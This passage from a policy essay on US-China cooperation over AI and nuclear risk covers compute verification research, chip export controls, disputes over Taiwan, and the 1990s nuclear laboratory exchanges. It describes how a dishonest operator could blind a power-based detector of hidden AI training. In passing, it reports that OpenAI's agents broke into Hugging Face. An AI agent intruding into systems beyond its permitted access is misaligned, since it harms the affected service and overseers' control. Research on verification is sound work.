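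AI researchers could do something similar on a rented computer that neither military uses. One country's team would attach its sensors while the other's tried to hide forbidden work, and then they would swap roles. To guard against backdoors, Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing shared checking tools in public, with large rewards for anyone who finds a flaw. They also point to the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries photograph each other's territory from the air, but only with certified cameras of a fixed resolution. An AI sensor could be limited in a similar way, showing what kind of work a chip was doing without revealing the model.

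### What AI verification research has shown

Most of this research concerns large data centres. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), describes six largely independent ways to check on the use of thousands of AI chips over several months. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between them, and outside sensors that measure such things as power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and spies. The technical methods need much more work, and governments could probably get around them today. Whistleblower programmes are almost ready to use, though their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. The Soviet case suggests that whistleblowing can be very valuable but slow.

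The best physical demonstration so far used one chip. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor to the power supply of an Nvidia processor and recorded 23.4 hours of current. The operator had declared that the chip would only sit idle or answer users' requests. A detector learned the pattern of this permitted work and flagged anything else. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches when the chip was training a model, including training disguised in five ways. It also caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary requests, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

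A dishonest operator could still defeat the detector. Its alarm threshold came from 340 stretches of supposedly permitted work. When Kimpson added 18 stretches of training, about a minute and a half, the detector stopped detecting any instances of one form of disguised training and gave no sign that anything was wrong. The inspectors would therefore have to control the chip while they recorded its normal behaviour. The test also used a small model, and the disguises did not adapt to the detector.

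Scale would be another difficulty. If 10,000 chips each produced one false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would face more than 1,100 an hour, although one false alarm is too few to estimate a rate. Inspectors would have to monitor a sample of the chips or find a way to combine the alarms.

A single meter on the building's power supply would avoid this. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) looks for the rhythm of large training runs, in which thousands of chips compute and then exchange results about once a second. The method detected at least 96% of undisguised runs, with false alarms in 1% of five-minute observations. The most effective disguise hid training in up to 73% of those observations, but at least 87% of runs using it were detected over a full day. In small experiments, this disguise required about two to nearly four times as much computing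 to get the same result. However, all the power data came from a simulation, and other equipment with a similar rhythm could also set off the alarm.

Cankaya and colleagues have designed a device to record everything that enters or leaves a data centre, but they have not built it. The device would give inspectors only fingerprints of the traffic. Inspectors could pick fingerprints at random and require the operator to produce the matching data inside a secure facility, where software would check it without showing it to the inspectors. Passive optical splitters would let each side watch what the other received, so neither would have to trust a chip made by the other. The designers expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration model in a few months.

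*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) surveyed 20 hardware mechanisms and found that those an international treaty would need most, such as meters inside chips and proofs of how a developer trained a model, are still in research and development. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests practising on export controls, where governments already have a use for such checks. That would speed up the engineering, but Beijing would be slow to trust a tool first used to enforce American restrictions. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that physical inspections can often replace missing technology, though inspections require the kind of access that both governments are least willing to give.

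This research would mainly help with model testing, one of the five safeguards in the table. Baker and colleagues give the example of a rule requiring developers, before they deploy a new model widely, to test how much it would increase access to weapons of mass destruction. Inspectors would have to confirm that the company had tested the same model it later released, and that it was not running a more dangerous one elsewhere. Sensors in data centres could help with both. They would be almost no help with NC3, because a program that sorts missile warnings or ranks a president's options might run on a single server in a bunker.

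### Whether an unchecked promise is worth having

War on the Rocks argues that the September 2026 dialogue and incident channel are worthwhile even though they include no verification or enforcement. It says they should be compared with having nothing, because the great powers have little appetite for arms control and AI would be hard to limit anyway. A promise also creates an expectation, so a country that departs from it gives its rival an early warning. The Biological Weapons Convention offers some support for this argument. It has no inspectors, but CBW Events credits it with a major part in keeping biological weapons from spreading as widely as many people had feared.

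The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history. An agreement also gives early warning of a breach only if the other side can see the breach, and nobody outside would see a change to warning software. Fujimoto and Benz accept that, without credible verification, arms control for military AI may bring only limited security.

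Each argument is right about a different kind of promise. A government that gives up something valuable in return for an unchecked promise takes a serious risk, because the other side gains by cheating. The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969 for its own reasons, before the convention existed, so Soviet cheating did not mean it had given up its arsenal for nothing. A promise to keep nuclear weapons under human control is similar, as long as each leader wants to keep the decision to use them anyway. Putting that promise in writing would still give officers a rule to cite if someone proposed an automatic system, and potential whistleblowers would know what counted as a violation.

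Neither government should base its plans on a promise it has not verified. If Beijing promised that an officer would confirm every missile warning against a second source, Washington should welcome the promise but still avoid any missile test or exercise that software might mistake for an attack.

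## How chip controls, Taiwan and secrecy can halt cooperation

Cooperation can stop even while both governments keep their promises. Since 1999, a spying scandal, a visit to Taiwan and a change of president have each halted work between the United States and China, including work both found useful. In the talks on AI, disputes over chips have caused the most trouble so far.

### Chips at the Geneva talks

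The day before the May 2024 talks, Martina and Hunnicutt reported in *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks* that American officials had ruled out negotiating over Washington's policies. The Los Angeles Times reported that the Chinese delegation still raised chip controls, after dismissing American worries about runaway AI as academic.

Each government also used its public account of the talks to complain. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024) said the United States had raised the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC". Beijing said it had taken "a stern stance" on American restrictions, according to a translation by Geopolitechs. The Chinese co-chair, Yang Tao, headed the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania. Because his job covered the whole relationship with Washington, he had more reason than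 a specialist in AI testing to bring up its main grievance.

Beijing argues that AI safety should not become a pretext for technological barriers, The Straits Times reports. Some heads of Chinese AI laboratories have said they lack computing power and may never catch up with American competitors, according to Daniel Remler, who took part in the Geneva talks for the State Department. If Washington limits China's access to chips and also proposes limits on what AI may do, both measures could keep China behind.

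Washington sees its lead as a safeguard. According to The Straits Times, Bessent said on 20 November that American laboratories had to stay ahead because their lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. A lead gives defenders time to repair their systems before equally strong open-weight models appear. But it does not protect against accidents with the leading models themselves. OpenAI's agents, for example, broke into Hugging Face. If Washington counts chip controls as a safety measure, it can hardly ask Beijing to treat safety and chips as separate subjects.

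On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department closed a gap in those controls that had let Chinese companies rent the best American chips in foreign data centres when they could not buy them. The new rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to any data centre that would give Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, puts the limit at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

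Beijing called the rule coercion and interference, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Skandal um Nvidia* (2026), but the Shenzhen summit went ahead. On 29 November Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, said Washington would tighten controls if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China, according to Global Times' *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*.

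The two governments could make AI talks less vulnerable to new chip measures by holding them on fixed dates, well away from summits. *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) notes that Trump often threatens or takes action on technology just before he meets Xi. The September AI talks took place just before a summit, and the White House expected the next exchange in the same month as another summit, so the talks fall in the weeks when a new chip measure is most likely.

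The Geneva talks showed that one delegation cannot keep chips off the agenda by itself. Each side could instead state its objections at the start and then let technical staff take over the talks. The staff could discuss incident notices or DNA screening without settling who may buy which chips.

### Taiwan and the contacts Beijing cut in 2022

In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. On 5 August the Chinese Foreign Ministry (2022) announced eight countermeasures. It cancelled talks between regional military commanders, talks on defence policy and meetings on safety at sea. It also suspended cooperation on illegal migrants, legal assistance in criminal cases, transnational crime, drugs and climate change.

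China has its own reasons to worry about drugs and the climate, but that shared interest did not protect the talks on those subjects. Beijing may even have chosen those talks because Washington wanted them more. The climate talks resumed about three months later, after Biden and Xi met in Bali, but the military talks stayed frozen until the two presidents met again in November 2023. Washington uses the same tactic, as when Secretary of State Antony Blinken postponed a trip to Beijing in February 2023 because of the Chinese balloon.

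Beijing did not freeze economic talks, and Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen met Vice-Premier Liu He in Zurich in January 2023 while military talks were still frozen. The AI dialogue is now part of the economic channel, so it might survive a crisis over Taiwan better than it would in a military channel. But it is also more exposed to trade disputes, and the current trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, according to Kang in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*.

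The governments could agree to keep sending incident notices even if they suspend everything else. Neither could enforce this, so the exemption would depend on what each would lose by breaking it. Beijing would be more reluctant to end the notices if Washington had already used them to warn it about American agents in Chinese networks than if Washington had used them only to complain. Washington therefore has a reason to send useful notices before any crisis.

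Keeping the notices separate from the meetings that review them would also help, because Beijing could then cancel an annual meeting in public protest while its duty officers kept receiving messages. Those messages would matter most during a crisis over Taiwan, when an unexplained intrusion would be most dangerous. Separation would not guarantee a response, however, since Beijing left the defence hotline off the 2022 list but still refused to take the American call about the balloon.

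### Why China refuses three-way nuclear limits

China has long said that the countries with the largest nuclear arsenals should make "drastic and substantive reductions" first, and that others should join the negotiations "when conditions are ripe". Wu (2019) quotes this position and cites the analyst Gregory Kulacki's view that a three-way treaty would make possible deep American cuts or large Chinese increases.

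In January 2025, the United States had an estimated 5,180 warheads and China about 600. If the United States, Russia and China all accepted New START's limit of 1,550 deployed warheads, China could more than double its arsenal. If they accepted a limit of 600 total warheads each, the United States would have to give up almost nine in ten of its warheads. If each cut its arsenal by half, the United States would keep about 2,590 warheads and China 300, which would worsen China's worries about surviving a first strike.

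Limits also require openness, which is riskier for the country with the smaller arsenal. Through New START's data exchanges, each side learned a great deal about where the other kept its missiles. An American president could accept that because many warheads were on submarines at sea. China relies more on hiding its missiles, and its analysts already fear that AI will help the United States find them. A precise declaration could give away their locations.

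The same caution has blocked much smaller projects. In 1996 American scientists proposed that the two countries jointly analyse the ground tremors from mining, so that nobody would mistake them for nuclear tests. China's nuclear test institute declined because the data might help outsiders work out the size of its past explosions, according to *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (Prindle, 1998).

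Washington replies that China's growth has made two-country arms control obsolete. When New START expired in February 2026, Secretary of State Marco Rubio wrote that arms control "can no longer be a bilateral issue" (Arab News, *US says new nuclear deal should include China*, 2026). Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's top arms control official, complained that China's arsenal had "no limits, no transparency, no declarations" (Naharnet, *US urges new three-way nuclear deal with Russia and China*).

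The United States has a strong case that China should be more open about its nuclear forces. The Singapore research school RSIS (2024) cites estimates that China had 350 warheads in 2021 and about 500 by January 2024. In November 2025 Beijing still described its forces as being at the minimum level its security required, while American intelligence reported missiles in a third of its new silos, according to Arms Control Today's *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity*. Other countries can't tell how large a force Beijing would consider the minimum. But the need for openness doesn't show that equal limits would be fair, and Beijing has the better argument on equal limits.

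Rules on AI can avoid the dispute if they don't involve counting weapons. A ban on machines deciding to launch applies equally to a country with 600 warheads and one with 5,000. Washington would have to avoid using the ban to ask about missile locations, because Beijing would then treat the whole subject as a trap. Beijing is open to some three-way arrangements. Kang reports that in Shenzhen, Xi proposed regular high-level exchanges and a crisis communication mechanism among the three powers.

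### The nuclear laboratories that worked together

American and Chinese nuclear weapons scientists worked together openly in the 1990s. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) is a history of the programme by Siegfried Hecker, who helped start it and directed the Los Alamos laboratory from 1986 to 1997. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Hecker worried about the security of nuclear material in China as well as in Russia. Before his October 1994 trip, Yang Fujia, a physicist with close ties to China's weapons programme, advised him to come either as a scientist and deal with the laboratories or as an official and deal with the government, with "no mixing".

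Three American weapons laboratories worked with the academy that designs China's warheads and with a civilian nuclear institute. No money went to China, and officials from six American agencies oversaw the work, according to Prindle, who managed the China projects at one of the laboratories. The programme covered subjects such as guarding nuclear material, controlling exports and verifying a ban on nuclear tests, but not weapons technology.

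At a workshop in August 1997, the Americans explained to Chinese weapons scientists how US laboratories helped control nuclear exports. China issued new export rules the same week, though the timing does not prove that the workshop influenced them. The American embassy valued the workshop as the "only inroad" into the military side of China's nuclear work. In 1998 the two sides demonstrated a complete system for guarding and tracking nuclear material at the civilian institute in Beijing.

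Washington also gained intelligence from its scientists' visits to China. The information they collected about Chinese test tunnels later helped the United States estimate the power of China's weapons more precisely, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2026). Three of the five Americans who visited the test site in 1990 worked in or with foreign intelligence analysis, Hecker writes, and the Chinese knew these three were not full-fledged weapons scientists. Both governments therefore had grounds to suspect the other wanted more than safety.

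In 1995 a Chinese informant gave the CIA evidence that Beijing possessed secret details of the W-88, a warhead for American submarines. A House committee led by Christopher Cox, which was originally investigating American satellite companies, took up the case. Its 1999 report claimed that China had stolen information on seven warheads. The chapter *PRC Theft of U.S. Nuclear Warhead Design* listed "extensive interactions" with laboratory scientists among China's methods, alongside spying and reading published papers.

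Los Alamos fired one of its scientists, Wen Ho Lee, in March 1999. Prosecutors never charged him with espionage. He spent months in solitary confinement, pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information, and received an apology from the judge.

A government panel under Admiral David Jeremiah found that China had obtained classified warhead information through espionage, though it had more likely used this to inform its own designs than to copy American ones. The panel also called for a separate assessment of the scientific contacts and noted their potential value. The Livermore laboratory's *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program* (1999) says that "elaborate controls" had governed the exchanges from the beginning. Hecker writes that nobody has ever proved the charge of Chinese spying at Los Alamos, though both he and Livermore had reasons to defend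 the programme.

The exchanges between the weapons laboratories ended anyway. American agencies and Congress discouraged contact, and Beijing cut off contact with the Energy Department's laboratories for several years. In late 2003 Linton Brooks, the American official in charge of nuclear weapons, wrote proposing to start again. General Qian Shaojun, who oversaw China's weapons research, wanted a letter stating that the earlier work had been "legal and mutually beneficial". Brooks could get the Bush administration to accept "legal" but not "beneficial". The exchanges never resumed, while China's weapons academy continued to work with Russia's.

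A joint AI project could prepare for this problem from its first year by having both sides sign a short annual statement of what each had gained and which controls they had followed. The statement would make the benefits harder to deny later, though it would not stop a congressional investigation.

### Laws that limit contact

American law would now make the laboratory exchanges difficult to repeat. The Atomic Energy Act keeps warhead design information secret. In October 1999, a few months after the public version of the Cox Report, Congress passed a defence law that bars contacts with the Chinese military if they would inappropriately expose American nuclear operations, surveillance or other advanced capabilities. The 1999 law would probably permit an incident notice that listed times and network addresses, but a demonstration of how American officers check missile warnings would be much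 harder to justify.

Since 2011 the Wolf Amendment, a clause in annual spending laws, has barred NASA and the White House science office from working directly with China unless they meet strict conditions. The US and China renewed their general science agreement in December 2024, but it covers only basic research and excludes critical technologies such as AI.

Chinese scientists also have to be careful about what they share. China widened its counter-espionage law in 2023 to cover documents and data related to "national security and interests", which the law does not define, and it tightened its state secrets law in 2024. An engineer in Shanghai might not know whether these laws allow her to tell Americans why a model failed. Both governments would need to give participants written permission that names the subjects they may discuss.

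Cooperation may stall even when the law permits it. A recent congressional report, *Containment Breach*, accuses the Energy Department of allowing research partnerships that help China's military. Hecker compares it with the Cox Report.

### Who represents each government

China created an arms control department in its Foreign Ministry in 1998. A year later, the United States merged its independent arms control agency into the State Department. The Chinese department now also handles AI, but in Washington several agencies share responsibility for it. American officials therefore have to agree among themselves before answering a Chinese proposal, and Chinese diplomats may not know which of them can make a commitment.

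The contrast is weaker in practice. China's arms control department did not lead the Chinese side in Geneva, and it does not lead the 2026 dialogue, which He Lifeng runs alongside trade. It also has no command over missiles. But its diplomats speak about military AI. In June 2026, Shen Jian, China's disarmament ambassador, told a UN meeting that military AI could increase the risk of miscalculation and that weapons should remain under human control, according to The Straits Times. Shen or his colleagues would be natural partners for talks on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) if Washington named an official to meet them.

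The US Treasury leads the safety dialogue and may also have helped write the chip restrictions that Beijing most dislikes. The Commerce Department said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the November chip rule, according to The Vanguard USA. If so, Bessent could warn He before new controls appear, but Beijing would also have an obvious person to ask for a deal that trades chips for safety.

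A new American administration can change the lead agency, the terminology and the willingness to talk. Biden's AI dialogue lapsed in this way in 2025, and the next inauguration is in January 2029. China has reorganisations too, but they need not stop technical work. Prindle found that when China reshuffled the bodies supervising its nuclear laboratories in 1998, the exchanges continued because the same institutes and scientists stayed in place. This is a reason for both countries to give the daily work on incidents or model testing to career staff.

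### Which protections have worked before

| Break | What stopped | What continued |
|---|---|---|
| Cox Report, 1999 | Exchanges between weapons laboratories | Work on civilian nuclear safety, and Chinese meetings with American academics |
| Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, 2022 | Military, crime, drug, migration and climate talks | Economic contacts |
| Change of American president, 2025 | Official talks on AI | Unofficial dialogues |

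Holding talks on each subject in a separate track has a mixed record. After 1999 the civilian nuclear institute eventually resumed work with American laboratories, and before the 2008 Beijing Olympics the two countries improved security at 11 facilities with radioactive material. A biosecurity track run by health and science agencies might similarly survive a dispute between the militaries. But in 2022 Beijing cut eight tracks on the same day, and RSIS is right that nobody can fully separate AI talks from the rest of the relationship. Separate tracks protect talks better from a dispute in another field than from a decision by Xi to punish Washington.

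Scientists can stay in contact when officials cannot. Hecker moved to Stanford University in 2005 and held workshops with people from the same Chinese weapons institutes for much of the next two decades. They discussed nuclear terrorism and compared their assessments of North Korea's nuclear tests, and both sides informed their governments. Hecker reports that a 2020 review by Brad Roberts of the Livermore laboratory found that such dialogues had improved understanding but not produced lasting policy changes. Scientists could therefore keep a draft glossary or a set of test methods ready for officials to adopt, but they could not run an incident channel.

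Routine meetings worked fairly well between Washington and Moscow. The American and Soviet navies continued their annual reviews of incidents at sea after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979. The US and China began similar meetings on safety at sea in 1998, but the routine did not stop Beijing from cancelling them in 2022. It probably did make them easier to restart in 2024, because nobody had to negotiate a new agreement first.

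The evidence for multilateral cover, or cooperation inside a larger group, is better than its slow pace might suggest. When talks on a nuclear test ban began in 1994, American and Chinese positions seemed irreconcilable on several points, according to Medeiros (2001), but both countries signed the treaty in 1996. Their officials also met in Beijing to prepare for the 2000 conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which produced its first consensus document since 1985. The conference took place only a year after the Cox Report and the American bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade.

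Neither country has ratified the nuclear test ban treaty, however, and Washington now accuses Beijing of conducting secret nuclear tests. Larger groups of countries are also too slow for an urgent warning about an AI agent, but they are better suited to technical standards. A Chinese official can more easily accept an international test for DNA screening software than an American test, and the international test would remain in place if Beijing suspended its talks with Washington.
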